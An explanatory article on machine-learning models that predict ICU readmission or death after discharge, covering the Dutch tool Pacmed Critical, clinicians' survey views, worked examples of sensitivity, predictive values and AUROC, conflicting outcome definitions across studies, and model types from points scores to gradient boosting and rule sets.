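# Predicting ICU Readmission: Missed Patients, Alert Fatigue and Performance Across Patient Groups

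## Leaving intensive care and predicting who will return

An intensive care unit (ICU) is a hospital department for patients whose organs are failing or could fail suddenly. Ventilators breathe for them, dialysis machines filter their blood, and pumps deliver drugs that maintain their blood pressure. Monitors track pulse, breathing and oxygen continuously. There is often one nurse for every two patients, while a nurse on an ordinary ward may look after four or five. A patient who moves to the ward loses most of this support at once, and a problem that ICU staff would catch in minutes can go unnoticed there for hours.

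Most patients discharged from intensive care do well on the ward, but a few die there or have to return to intensive care. Doctors call such a return an ICU readmission. To identify these patients before they leave intensive care, hospitals and researchers use machine-learning models, programs that learn from past patients' records which measurements tend to precede a bad outcome. For each new patient, the model produces a risk estimate, the probability of that outcome within a set period, which ranges from 48 hours to 30 days depending on the model.

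### The discharge decision

Intensivists, the doctors who specialise in intensive care, judge each day which patients can safely leave. They can discharge a patient too early or too late, as van Elst explains in *LUMC ontwikkelt AI-model dat kans op IC-heropnames voorspelt en uitlegt* (2026). Leaving too early raises the risk of readmission, which is associated with complications and a higher risk of death. Staying longer raises risks such as hospital infection. Sesmu Arbous of Leiden University Medical Center adds, in ICT&health's *Pacmed Critical*, that a late discharge delays rehabilitation and can cause needless psychological harm.

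A patient who stays in intensive care too long also takes up a bed, which is 3 to 5% of the beds at the three Dutch hospital ICUs discussed most below (they have 32, 24 and 20). Paul Elbers, an intensivist at Amsterdam University Medical Center (Amsterdam UMC), told SmartHealth that the next patient may need that bed much more.

Patients who return to intensive care die more often than those who do not, but this does not show how many deaths a later discharge would have prevented, because sicker patients are more likely both to return and to die. Some discharges undoubtedly come too soon, but it is much harder to say how many.

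A prediction model may help with discharge decisions because a checklist alone does not settle them. McWilliams, Lawson and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a decision support tool for intensive care discharge*, applied a previously proposed set of discharge criteria to the records of 1,870 patients from a Bristol ICU and 7,592 from MIMIC-III, an American research database. In both groups, few of the patients who were discharged successfully had met all the criteria; their doctors had relied on judgment.

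Van der Meijden's *Leveraging AI-based prediction in perioperative and critical care* (2025) reports a survey of ICU doctors in Leiden and Amsterdam about discharge decisions. The questionnaire went to 93 doctors in the second half of 2021, and 64 replied. Of these, 95% called readmission risk an important factor, but 73% also took bed availability into account. Several wrote that they would accept a high risk of readmission if the discharge freed a bed for, say, a liver-transplant patient. In answer to an open question about what else mattered, they most often named the level of care on the receiving ward. So whether a patient is discharged might reasonably depend on how well staffed the ward is that day.

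Of the doctors, 36% said the decision is complex and 34% said it is not. The mix of patients may explain this split, since hard cases are a minority. In a later dataset of 44,837 patients from the three hospitals, about three-quarters had spent three days or less in intensive care, and 42% had come in for heart surgery, after which discharge largely follows a local protocol. In the survey, 69% of the doctors picked patients with a long stay as hard cases, and just as many picked patients who had already been readmitted once. On average, the doctors rated their certainty that a discharged patient would not return at 7 out of 10.

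### What a prediction tool adds: Pacmed Critical

Pacmed Critical is a commercial product for use when patients leave intensive care. The Amsterdam software company Pacmed developed it with intensivists at Amsterdam UMC, and it carries the CE mark that medical software needs for sale in the European Union. The fullest recent account is *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* by Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025). Some of them work for Pacmed, the lead author was once a part-time employee there, and Amsterdam UMC is entitled to royalties from the company.

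The software uses data that the hospital already collects, such as vital signs, laboratory results and the settings of organ-support machines. It summarises each type of data in a few numbers; for blood pressure, these are the mean, lowest, highest and last values of the previous 24 hours. The version that Dam and colleagues studied used 52 such inputs. Pacmed trains a separate model for each hospital on data from that hospital's past patients, then runs it on live data from current patients.

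The model predicts a composite outcome, which counts patients who are either readmitted to the ICU or die within 7 days of leaving it. News reports often mention only readmission. The difference matters at the bedside because a 20% risk could mean a patient who will probably need another few days of oxygen or one who may die. One doctor in the Leiden and Amsterdam survey objected to combining the two for this reason, since they would accept a high risk of readmission but not of death.

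The doctor's screen shows the current risk estimate, how it has changed over time, and a list of the factors behind it, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam hospital to use AI to guide ICU discharges in world’s first* (2022). The list is there because doctors want it. In the survey, 89% said they needed to see what had contributed to a prediction, and two wrote that they could not consider the tool safe or trustworthy otherwise.

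Kroese and Thoral describe in *Artificial Intelligence adviseert Amsterdam UMC bij ontslag IC-patiënt* how doctors consult the tool for patients who are already candidates for discharge. This restriction makes technical sense too, because the model was trained on patients whom doctors had judged fit to leave, so its estimate for someone still far from ready is an extrapolation. The study by Dam and colleagues also excluded patients in palliative care, patients with orders against resuscitation or intubation, those transferring to another hospital, and anyone who had stayed less than 12 hours or more than 30 days. Excluding stays over 30 days is awkward because the surveyed doctors most wanted help with long stays.

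Of those doctors, 44% wanted the estimate at the late-morning grand round or bedside consultation, 38% at the morning handover and 33% on the morning round. They could choose more than one time. They stated these preferences before the tool arrived, and their actual habits may differ.

The intensivist makes the final decision and is responsible for it. Amsterdam UMC's doctors described the software to NL Times as "a kind of second opinion". In ICT&health's *Dutch OLVG hospital starts using AI in the ICU* (2023), Wouter Kroese, a co-founder of Pacmed, supported leaving the decision to doctors because they can see the colour in a patient's cheeks and the model has no data on that.

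It is unclear how many hospitals use it now. In June 2025 Dam and colleagues wrote that three Dutch hospitals had it in clinical practice, and their data came from Amsterdam UMC, OLVG (a large teaching hospital in Amsterdam) and Maasstad in Rotterdam. Three months earlier, in Amsterdam Economic Board's *Pacmed*, Kroese had listed Amsterdam UMC, OLVG and the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven, with a fourth installation under way at Medisch Spectrum Twente. If Twente finished its installation and no hospital has withdrawn, the total is five. OLVG signed a new contract with Pacmed in June 2026. Wilman (2026), in *OLVG sluit nieuwe deal met AI-onderneming voor intensievere samenwerking*, writes that the two had so far worked together mainly on decision support in the ICU and would now add the planning of beds and staff.

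The Leiden hospital, where half of the surveyed doctors worked, has developed its own model, which sorts patients into five risk groups by explicit criteria. One group consists of patients whose white blood cell count rises clearly in the last 24 hours before discharge, which can be a sign of infection. These patients returned more than three times as often as average. Van Elst reports that the hospital was not using the model in practice as of August 2026.

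Wide use is not evidence of benefit. A registered trial of Pacmed Critical, listed by Syfrah, tests whether the display changes discharge decisions. But doctors first need to know how to act on a predicted risk such as 12%. The survey asked doctors at what risk they would postpone a discharge, and the median answer was 40% in Leiden and 20% in Amsterdam. They had not been told that only about 5% of patients have the outcome, so most estimates fall far below both thresholds. Judging such a tool takes several measures, which are easiest to explain together in one example.

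### A thousand discharges

In a made-up group of 1,000 patients discharged from intensive care, 70 are readmitted to the ICU or die within 7 days. The base rate is the share of discharged patients who have this outcome. Here it is 7%, close to what Dam and colleagues recorded at Maasstad and OLVG. The hospital chooses a threshold, and the tool flags every patient whose risk estimate reaches it. If the software also sends the flag to a clinician, that message is an alert. To keep the counting simple, each patient gets one estimate, on the day of discharge.

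Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the tool flags. If it is 50%, the tool flags 35 of the 70 patients with the outcome and misses the other 35, the false negatives. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the tool leaves unflagged. If it is 80%, the tool correctly leaves 744 of the remaining 930 unflagged and wrongly flags 186, the false positives.

| | Returned or died within 7 days | Did neither | Total |
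|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 186 | 221 |
| Not flagged | 35 | 744 | 779 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Both measures start from the outcome, which nobody knows on the day of discharge. A doctor needs to reason from the flag to the outcome, along the rows of the table. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 35 out of 221, or 16%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it, here 744 out of 779, or 95.5%.

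That second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a doctor with no tool who assumed that every patient would be fine would be right 93% of the time. The tool splits a group with a 7% risk into a smaller group at 16% and a larger one at 4.5%. This is useful, since the flagged patients have about three and a half times the risk of the others, but five out of six flagged patients would have done well on the ward.

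Predictive values also change with the base rate. If only 20 patients in 1,000 have the outcome, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity flags 10 of them and 196 patients without it, so its positive predictive value drops to 5%.

Each pair of sensitivity and specificity belongs to one threshold. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome got a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The example contains 70 × 930 = 65,100 such pairs of patients, and at an AUROC of 0.72 the tool ranks about 47,000 of them correctly.

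Deriving the 0.72 from the table requires the common assumption that, on some suitable scale, the estimates form two bell curves of equal width, one for patients with the outcome and one for the rest. The threshold catches half of the first group, so it lies at the centre of their curve. It lies above 80% of the second group, so it is 0.84 standard deviations above the centre of theirs. The two centres are therefore 0.84 standard deviations apart. The difference between the scores of two randomly chosen patients, one from each group, has a standard deviation √2, or 1.41, times that of a single score. Dividing 0.84 by 1.41 gives 0.595, and 72% of a normal curve lies below that point. Dam and colleagues measured values between about 0.69 and 0.77 for Pacmed Critical, depending on whose model they tested on whose patients, so the made-up tool is realistic.

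A tool with a good AUROC can still perform badly if its threshold is poorly chosen. With the same two curves, a hospital could lower the threshold until the tool caught 56 of the 70 patients who would be readmitted. The tool would then wrongly flag 465 people, half of those who would not be readmitted.

The AUROC also doesn't show whether the percentages themselves are right, because it depends only on their order. If every estimate were doubled, it would stay at 0.72, but a patient with a 7% risk would appear on the screen with 14%. Calibration is the agreement between estimated risks and observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 of every 100 patients rated at 10% go on to have the outcome. This matters a great deal when doctors compare the percentage on the screen with a personal limit. When Dam and colleagues ran OLVG's model on Amsterdam UMC's patients, deliberately without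 adjusting it, the average estimate was 10.0% and the true rate was 5.9%. In the survey, 10% was also the median risk up to which Amsterdam doctors would discharge a patient.

### Three questions about safety

OLVG's data contain roughly 1,300 patients a year, so a similar unit would reach the 1,000 discharges in about nine months. About every eight days, a patient the tool had not flagged would return to intensive care or die. The doctor might have kept some of those 35 patients longer without a reassuring number on the screen.

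Wrong flags would be more frequent, at nearly five a week. If each delayed a discharge by one day, the unit would use 186 bed-days on patients who were ready to leave, while others waited for a bed. After so many false warnings, doctors might also start to ignore the flags, including the one in six that is right. The unit would have to decide how many wrong flags to accept to catch one more patient.

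The totals also don't show which patients the tool missed or wrongly flagged, so a hospital that checked only the overall figures could not tell whether the errors fell evenly across patient groups. Suppose that 35 of the 70 readmitted patients had come in for surgery and 35 had not, and that the tool caught 25 of the surgical patients and 10 of the others. Its sensitivity would be 50% overall, but 71% for the surgical patients and 29% for the others.

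## What counts as an ICU readmission

To train a model, researchers label each past patient 1 if they had the outcome and 0 if they did not, then adjust the model until its risk estimates fit the labels as closely as possible. They must first decide which patients to label 1. Patients return to intensive care after ten hours or after three weeks, from the ward or from home, in septic shock or for an operation scheduled a month earlier. Others die on the ward without returning. Two teams can label the same patients differently, and their models will then produce different estimates of "readmission risk" for the same person.

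### How many return, and how soon

In *The epidemiology of ICU readmissions across ten health systems*, Amagai, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) counted returns to the ICU among 185,241 adult ICU admissions, excluding returns that followed a planned operation or procedure. The records came from the MIMIC-IV database, the successor to MIMIC-III, and from 19 American hospitals in the CLIF consortium, whose members keep ICU data in a common format. The CLIF data cover January 2020 to December 2021. Each site analysed its own records, so no patient-level data left the hospital.

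Of the patients discharged from intensive care, 8.6% returned during the same hospital stay. The rate of unplanned returns was 1.9% within 24 hours, 3.4% within 48 hours and 4.5% within 72 hours. Among patients who returned, 20.6% died in hospital, compared with 2.1% of the others. Breathing support was more common in second ICU stays than in first stays (42.3% against 35.3%), as was the use of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure (26.1% against 23.1%). The data come from pandemic years, so the rates may not be typical.

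With a 72-hour label, 45 of every 1,000 ICU discharges count as readmissions. About 41 more patients return later in the same hospital stay but are labeled 0, like patients who recover and go home. With a 24-hour label, only 19 count as readmissions, which leaves a model few positive cases to learn from and makes a low positive predictive value almost unavoidable.

The timing of readmissions also varies between countries. Ohbe, Sasabuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of and hospital-level variation in intensive care unit readmissions in Japan*, followed 552,545 patients in 401 hospitals. Only 0.9% returned to intensive care within two calendar days of leaving it, while 4.0% returned at some point in the same hospital stay. A third of those same-stay returns came 14 days or more after discharge from intensive care, and an eighth came after 30 days or more. In the Silesian registry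 used in *Readmissions to General ICUs in a Geographic Area of Poland*, readmissions made up a similar 3.9% of ICU stays, but 91% of them took place within two weeks. Long hospital stays probably explain part of the Japanese pattern, because a same-stay return is counted only if the patient has not yet gone home.

Prediction models use windows ranging from 24 hours to 30 days. *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (2026) counts returns within 24 hours, and *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) counts them within 72. Pacmed Critical uses a 7-day window, as does a Korean model in *AI-Driven Predictions of Readmission and Mortality for Improved Discharge Decisions* (2026). Both require the return to happen in the same hospital stay and also count deaths. Models with a 30-day window usually include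 patients who went home and came back. AUROCs are hard to compare across these definitions, even when both papers have "ICU readmission" in the title.

### An interval derived from data

Brown, Ratcliffe and Halpern (2013), in *An empirical derivation of the optimal time interval for defining ICU readmissions*, looked for a window useful for judging ICU quality. They took 214,692 patients from 157 American ICUs, of whom 1.0% returned within 24 hours and 4.2% within 7 days. They lengthened the window step by step, each time measuring how strongly a return was linked to the patient's own characteristics and to the circumstances of the discharge, such as how full the ICU was that day. They did this to find the points at which these links changed permanently.

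As the window grew, readmission became less strongly linked to discharge circumstances and to ICU treatments such as ventilation, with turning points at 30 to 48 hours. It became more strongly linked to patient characteristics once the window passed 48 to 60 hours. So a return in the first two days reflects how and when the patient left the ICU more than a later return does.

Brown and colleagues chose a limit of two full calendar days over one of 48 hours because most returns happen in the afternoon, whatever the time of discharge. Suppose two patients leave intensive care on a Monday, one at 11 in the morning and one at 7 in the evening, and both return on Wednesday at 3 in the afternoon. A 48-hour limit would count only the second return, while counting to the end of Wednesday would include both.

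Ohbe and colleagues note that professional societies in Europe, the United States, and Australia and New Zealand have proposed early readmission as a quality indicator. India's society uses a 24-hour window within one hospital stay, and warns in *Quality indicators for ICU* that a readmission rate of zero is also a bad sign, because it suggests that doctors are keeping patients who could leave. It is less clear whether the rate measures quality at all. Brown and colleagues left that question open, and Ohbe's team found large differences between hospitals in Japan even after adjusting for the patients and the hospitals' known features.

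Some developers of prediction models have adopted the short window for the same reason. Koumantakis, Remoundou and colleagues (2025) chose 48 hours in *Read-ICU* because of its link to the quality of ICU care, citing Brown's study. Three members of that team later used 30 days in *Mitigating Clinical Confounding in AI Models* (Remoundou, Koumantakis and Roussaki, 2026). They explain that counting only returns within the same hospital stay is clinically more specific but leaves too few cases to train a deep-learning model, and that most similar studies use 30 days. These are reasonable concerns when building a model, but they are unrelated to whether a patient was ready to leave the ICU.

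### Where the 30 days came from

The 30-day window comes from research and policy on hospital readmission, which means a return to any hospital bed after going home. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a programme that cuts payments from Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, to hospitals whose 30-day readmission rates are higher than expected. In *Analysis and prediction of unplanned intensive care unit readmission*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2019) begin their argument for an ICU model by citing these penalties, which had reached nearly $2.5 billion since October 2012.

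The payment rule, by contrast, measures time from hospital discharge and counts admission to any acute hospital for almost any cause. A patient who moves from intensive care to the ward and back has not left the hospital, so the rule doesn't count that return as a readmission.

Even for hospital readmission, the number of days within which a return counts is partly a matter of custom. Researchers in the United Kingdom commonly use 28 days, according to the Hong Kong study *Unplanned readmission rates, length of hospital stay, mortality, and medical costs*, which also cites two statistical analyses in favour of 30. Demir, Chaussalet and colleagues, in *Emergency readmission criterion*, mention proposals ranging from 14 to 180 days. AJMC's *Are 30-Day Hospital Readmissions Really a Good Measure of Quality?* reports an analysis that favoured 7 days or fewer as a measure of hospital quality.

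Long windows are less trustworthy partly because people come back with new problems. I.M. Matters' *Readmission causes, timing and reductions analyzed* (2013) summarises a study of Medicare patients hospitalised for heart failure, a heart attack or pneumonia. Depending on the condition, 18% to 25% were back within 30 days, most for a different reason from the original one. These were hospital patients in general, but the same can happen after intensive care. If someone leaves in good condition after heart surgery and returns on day 25 with pneumonia, the doctor learns very little about the discharge.

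The Japanese data support this argument. Patients who went from intensive care to an intermediate care unit, which has more nurses and monitors than a ward, had a lower risk of early return after adjustment, but their risk of returning at any time in the stay was no lower. Extra care just after discharge seems to affect the early returns and to make little difference to the total. (In the American data, hospitals with such units had about the same rates of unplanned return as those without, but that compares hospitals, whose patients may differ.)

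For a patient, going back on a ventilator on day 12 is as frightening and dangerous as on day 2, no matter who was responsible. Two days may also be too short to catch harm that begins at discharge, because a partly treated infection can take longer than that to become an emergency. *ICU Readmission and In-Hospital Mortality Rates for Patients Discharged from the ICU* (Papadakis, Proklou and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients who returned to a 12-bed Greek unit within 7 days did so 3.2 days after discharge on average. Septic shock and acute respiratory failure caused more than 70% of these returns. A two-day window would have excluded many of these patients.

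Both arguments are sound, but they suit different decisions. Keeping a patient in intensive care for one more night can only prevent harm that staff could detect or treat during that night, so the relevant period is a few days, and 7 is a defensible upper limit. A 30-day period makes more sense for deciding whom ICU nurses should visit on the ward, or who needs a check-up after going home. But a 30-day estimate can mislead a doctor who is deciding about tonight, because a frail patient with several chronic diseases may have a high 30-day risk that another night, or another week, in intensive care would not lower.

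### Planned returns, treatment limits and other hospitals

Surgeons sometimes operate in stages, so a patient may leave intensive care with a second operation and ICU stay already booked. If that return is labeled a readmission, the model learns that patients awaiting surgery are dangerous to discharge. Most researchers therefore want to count only unplanned returns, but *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (2018), which predicted hospital readmission, notes that "unplanned" has no standard definition. Hospital records seldom have a field for whether a return was planned, so researchers infer it from other information. Remoundou and colleagues count only returns to a specified list of ICUs, which excludes units that mainly prepare people for surgery. A cruder filter could drop every return that follows an operation, but it would also drop patients who bleed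 on the ward and need emergency surgery before returning to intensive care. Lin and colleagues use "unplanned" in their title, but their label does not separate planned returns from unplanned ones.

A treatment limit is an agreement that doctors will not use certain treatments, often because the patient does not want them or because they would no longer help. If the agreement rules out a return to intensive care, the patient's chance of readmission is close to zero however ill they become. A model that predicts only readmission would correctly give this patient a low estimate, but a ward nurse could easily misread it as a sign that the patient is doing well. Adding death to the outcome would make the estimate reflect the patient's risk of dying, but it would also count expected, comfortable deaths, which do not mean that the discharge failed.

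Dam and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding these patients, and Papadakis and colleagues exclude those discharged for palliative care. This is sensible if the tool also shows no estimate for such patients in daily use. It is imperfect, though, because an order against resuscitation, which is a common limit, does not always rule out a return to intensive care. Many patients and families also agree on limits only after things go wrong on the ward. Researchers who exclude patients because of an order from day 4 are using information that nobody had on the day of discharge, and are removing some of the people whose discharge went badly.

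Most datasets don't record returns to another hospital. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from one hospital in Boston, so a patient who goes home and then enters an ICU elsewhere is counted as not readmitted. *Scalable and accurate deep learning* also counts only readmissions to the same institution, whereas the Medicare rule counts those to any acute hospital. A label restricted to the same hospital stay largely avoids this problem, except for patients transferred directly to another hospital, whom both the Dutch and the Greek teams exclude. The missing returns are more of a concern with a 30-day label, which also misses people who need intensive care but never reach it.

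### When the patient dies first

A patient who dies on the ward can no longer be readmitted, so statisticians call death a competing event. Such deaths are too common to ignore. *Readmissions and Death after ICU Discharge*, an analysis of 704,963 patients from 402 American ICUs, found that within 48 hours 2.54% returned and 0.92% died, including 499 patients who did both. For every three patients who returned, about one died without returning. Of the 1,190 patients who left the Greek unit for a ward, 126 were readmitted and 192 died in hospital without readmission.

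Papadakis and colleagues found that SAPS III, a standard score of how ill patients are on admission, predicted death on the ward better than readmission. Its AUROC was 0.81 for death, 0.64 for readmission and 0.78 for the two combined. A model may therefore do well on a composite outcome largely because it predicts deaths, so a hospital that mainly wants to prevent readmissions should ask for separate figures.

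Lin and colleagues count deaths. They used 48,393 ICU stays from MIMIC-III, all of adults who left intensive care alive, and gave a 1 to four groups:

- 3,555 stays after which the patient went to a ward and returned to intensive care
- 1,974 after which the patient went to a ward and died
- 3,205 after which the patient left hospital and returned to intensive care within 30 days
- 2,556 after which the patient left hospital and died within 30 days

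If the groups do not overlap, 23% of all stays were labeled 1, and in 40% of those the patient died without returning to the ICU. "Readmission" is a misleading name for this outcome, but it suits a discharge decision fairly well because patients who died soon after leaving are not counted as successes.

Zhang, Hadfi and Ito (2026), in *Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment*, use the same database and also describe a 30-day window. They assign a 1 to patients who return to intensive care during the same stay or within 30 days after going home. They assign a 0 to anyone who died in hospital, which they say eliminates "logical contradictions". Taken literally, this rule assigns a 0 even to a patient who returned to intensive care and died there. Remoundou and colleagues instead exclude everyone who died in hospital or within the 30 days.

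The table applies the four definitions to five patients, counting days from the end of the first ICU stay.

| What happened to the patient | Dam and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Remoundou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back in the ICU on day 3, survives | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Goes home, back in the ICU on day 20, survives | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dies on the ward on day 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Excluded |
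| Back in the ICU on day 3, dies there | 1 | 1 | 0 | Excluded |
| Goes home, dies there on day 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Excluded |

Zhang and colleagues describe their 0 as censoring, but a 0 in a yes-or-no label puts a patient who died in the same class as one who went home well. Censoring normally refers to a step in time-to-event analysis, where a patient who dies on day 3 contributes three days without a return and then leaves the calculation, with nothing assumed about day 4. Ohbe and colleagues censored ward deaths this way in a secondary analysis, after excluding them from their main one.

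Labelling deaths as 0, the same as recoveries, can lead a model to estimate a lower risk for sicker patients because so many of them die. In a made-up example, 100 moderately ill patients include 15 who return to intensive care and survive, 5 who die in hospital and 80 who recover. Among 100 gravely ill patients, 10 return and survive, 50 die in hospital and 40 recover. A model that fits these data well will estimate a risk of 15% for the first group and 10% for the second. Counting deaths as well as returns gives 20% and 60%. With deaths labelled 0, failing kidneys or fading consciousness can lower the estimate when they should raise it.

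The size of this effect depends on how many patients die rather than return, and Zhang and colleagues do not measure it. One of their examples shows how it can arise. Before the final model estimates readmission, language models summarise the patient's notes and score the risks of death and readmission from 1 to 10, with 7 or more counting as high. A 68-year-old man with a new, dangerously fast heart rhythm, who alternated between confusion and near-unconsciousness, scored 8 for death and 6 for readmission. He died in hospital. Because his readmission label was 0, the 6 counted as correct, and the system stored his case as an example to follow when scoring similar patients. The language models also generated a rule for their own use against predicting a high readmission risk when a patient's remaining problems stem from a move to comfort care, an order against resuscitation or a hospice placement.

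A manager could use such a label to forecast how many former patients will need an ICU bed next week, provided it still counted those who return and then die. Zhang and colleagues, however, propose their system for discharge decisions, where a low estimate for a dying patient could falsely reassure the doctor. The usual tests would not reveal this problem because they compare the estimates with the same labels. In the made-up example, the model that gives the gravely ill group a 10% risk of readmission is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC improves when it ranks patients who died below patients who were readmitted.

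## How the models estimate risk and how accurate they are

To predict a new patient's label, a model needs a description of that patient before discharge. Most models need this description as one row of numbers, with the same columns for every patient. Hospital records aren't organized this way, because measurements are taken at different intervals. A monitor may store a heart rate every minute, while the laboratory reports kidney function once or twice a day and doctors order some tests only when they are worried.

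### From patient record to model input

Researchers summarise each patient's measurements to produce inputs for a model. In *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*, Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025) used data from 12,172 ICU stays in Leiden. They calculated the mean, spread, minimum, maximum and number of measurements of each variable for the first 24 hours, the last 24 hours and the whole stay, which produced 550 numbers per patient. The last 24 hours matter because they show the patient's condition on leaving the ICU. Omar Badawi and Michael Breslow's two models in *Readmissions and Death after ICU Discharge* used only data from those hours, apart from a few facts known at admission, such as age and diagnosis.

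Many cells in such a table are empty. On the last day, 94% of the patients in Badawi and Breslow's training data had no measurement of lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, and 44% had no score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside test of consciousness. The crudest way to fill a gap is to use the average across all patients, as Yang and colleagues did after dropping most variables that were missing for over half of them. Other researchers use the patient's last known value. Badawi and Breslow used multiple imputation for most inputs, making five copies of the data and filling the gaps in each copy with plausible values predicted from the patient's other measurements.

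A missing measurement can also be informative, because staff measure what worries them. Patients who had at least one lactate test on the last day, whatever its result, had 26% higher odds of returning within 48 hours. Yang and colleagues therefore added columns that mark missing values. These columns partly reflect staff habits, so they can mean something different in another hospital.

Careless handling of missing readings can distort the data badly. Zhang and colleagues report an average oxygen saturation of 73% and an average body temperature of 69 °F (20 °C) for their 20,000 ICU stays. The medians are close to normal, so their software probably stored missing readings as zeros.

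### A points score: SWIFT

The simplest way to turn inputs into a risk estimate is to give each one a weight and add them up. The Stability and Workload Index for Transfer (SWIFT), a score from 2008, does this with five inputs:

- where the patient was before intensive care
- the length of the ICU stay
- the latest Glasgow Coma Scale score
- the latest oxygen level in arterial blood, relative to the oxygen supplied
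- the latest carbon dioxide level in the blood

Its developers used logistic regression, which assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₅x₅

where p is the patient's risk, each x is an input and each b is a weight fitted to past patients. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds. Suppose a long stay adds 0.8 to the left-hand side and a high carbon dioxide level adds 0.4. The long stay then multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or 2.2. To make a score that a doctor can add up on paper, researchers round the weights to whole points, here 2 and 1.

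A weighted sum assumes that risk moves steadily in one direction as an input rises, which is often false. For heart rate, Badawi and Breslow fitted a line that bends at 60 beats per minute. In their data, the odds of death within 48 hours fell by 6% for each extra beat per minute up to 60 and rose by 5% for each one above that. A points score usually divides the input into bands instead and assigns points to each band.

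SWIFT has performed less well since its introduction. In *AI-Driven Predictions of Readmission and Mortality for Improved Discharge Decisions*, Heo and colleagues tested it on readmission or death within 7 days and found an AUROC of 0.69 in Boston and 0.68 in a Korean hospital. They also cite two earlier tests, with AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.51.

### Trees and neural networks

A decision tree splits patients by yes-or-no questions, such as whether urea is above 12, and gives everyone at the end of a branch the same risk estimate. A single small tree gives only rough estimates, so gradient boosting, the method behind Pacmed Critical, builds hundreds of trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

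In a made-up example, the base rate is 7%, so every patient starts at log(0.07 / 0.93) = −2.59. The first tree adds 0.5 for patients with high urea. Those who also breathe fast are still readmitted more often than estimated, so the second tree adds 0.3 for them. Their total is −1.79, which converts back to a risk of 14%. Fast breathing raises the estimate here only when urea is high, and a plain points score can't express that kind of combination.

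Tree-based models still work from a summary row, whereas a recurrent neural network processes the measurements in order of time. The network keeps a short list of numbers as a running memory, updates the list with each new set of measurements, and converts the final list into a risk estimate. It learns the rules for updating and converting during training. Heo and colleagues gave their network 26 variables, averaged by day, and a memory of 32 numbers. Their network fills gaps in the data itself, because training also sets how quickly an old measurement loses its influence. They acknowledge that daily averages can hide an hour of abnormal measurements.

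### Five rules from Leiden

Gradient boosting and neural networks produce estimates that nobody can check by hand. Yang and colleagues wanted a model that a doctor could read in full. Their algorithm searched the 550 inputs for short rules that identify patients with an unusually high or low rate of return to intensive care or the medium care unit within 7 days, not counting deaths. It found five, and the patients who meet none of them form a sixth group.

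| Condition | Patients | Returned within 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Highest urea of the stay at least 12.1, and median breathing rate in the last 24 hours at least 23.5 | 494 | 22.3% |
| Slowest blood clotting time (APTT) of the stay at least 43.1, and mean urea at least 16.3 | 548 | 19.9% |
| Mean white blood cell count in the last 24 hours at least 20.8 | 464 | 16.2% |
| At least 6 potassium measurements in the first 24 hours, and not admitted after heart or chest surgery | 1,979 | 13.1% |
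| At least 2 platelet counts in the first 24 hours, last urea below 9.2, and admitted after heart or chest surgery | 3,922 | 1.9% |
| None of these | 3,220 | 5.9% |

The white-cell group returned about 2.4 times as often as the average patient (6.7%), less than the threefold difference in van Elst's news report.

The first rule combines a sign of failing kidneys with a sign of laboured breathing. A woman whose urea peaked at 15 in her first week and whose median breathing rate over the last day was 25 meets both conditions, so her estimate is 22.3%, the share of the 494 similar patients who were readmitted. Another night in intensive care might slow her breathing, but she would still meet the urea condition, because the rule uses the highest value of the whole stay. If her breathing rate were 23 and she met no other rule, her estimate would drop to 5.9%, although a difference of two breaths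 a minute does not cut a real patient's risk by three-quarters.

When a patient meets more than one rule, the model pools everyone who meets any of those rules and uses the combined group's readmission rate. About 110 of the 494 patients under the first rule returned, as did about 75 of the 464 under the white-cell rule. Suppose that 60 patients met both rules and 15 of them returned, a rate of 25%. The model would estimate their risk as (110 + 75 − 15) / (494 + 464 − 60), or 19%. That is also below its estimate for someone with fast breathing and high urea alone, so meeting the second rule lowers the patient's estimated risk. Yang and colleagues say the algorithm favours overlapping rules that have similar risks, which limits this error.

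On patients not used to train the algorithm, the rule set reached an AUROC of 0.705 and XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program, reached 0.752. The gap is uncertain because the test group contained only about 160 returns. The rule set seems worth using despite an AUROC a few hundredths lower, because it fits on an index card and another hospital could check each rule by counting its own patients. But nobody has tested whether doctors find the rules useful.

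### Testing, and information from the future

Flexible models can fit patterns that occur only in their training patients, so researchers must test them on other patients. Yang and colleagues set aside a random fifth of their patients for testing. In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into parts, often ten, and test the model on each part once after training it on the rest. A stricter test uses patients from later years, and the strictest uses patients from another hospital.

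All of these tests can mislead if the inputs contain information that nobody had when the patient left intensive care, a problem called leakage. In a made-up example, 70 of 1,000 patients return. Of those 70, 35 develop septic shock on the ward, and the hospital records a code for it. Only 9 of the other 930 patients have that code. Used alone as a predictor in the finished database, the code gives an AUROC of 0.75. On the day of ICU discharge, none of the 35 has the code yet, so it can't help the doctor.

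Billing codes and discharge summaries can give a model information that a doctor would not have when deciding about an ICU discharge. Zhang and colleagues use both. Their codes are diagnosis codes and diagnosis-related groups, the categories that set what American hospitals charge for a stay. Coders normally assign these from the complete record after the patient has gone home, but Zhang and colleagues do not say when theirs were entered. Doctors write discharge summaries at the end of the hospital stay, and the summaries would normally mention a return to intensive care during it.

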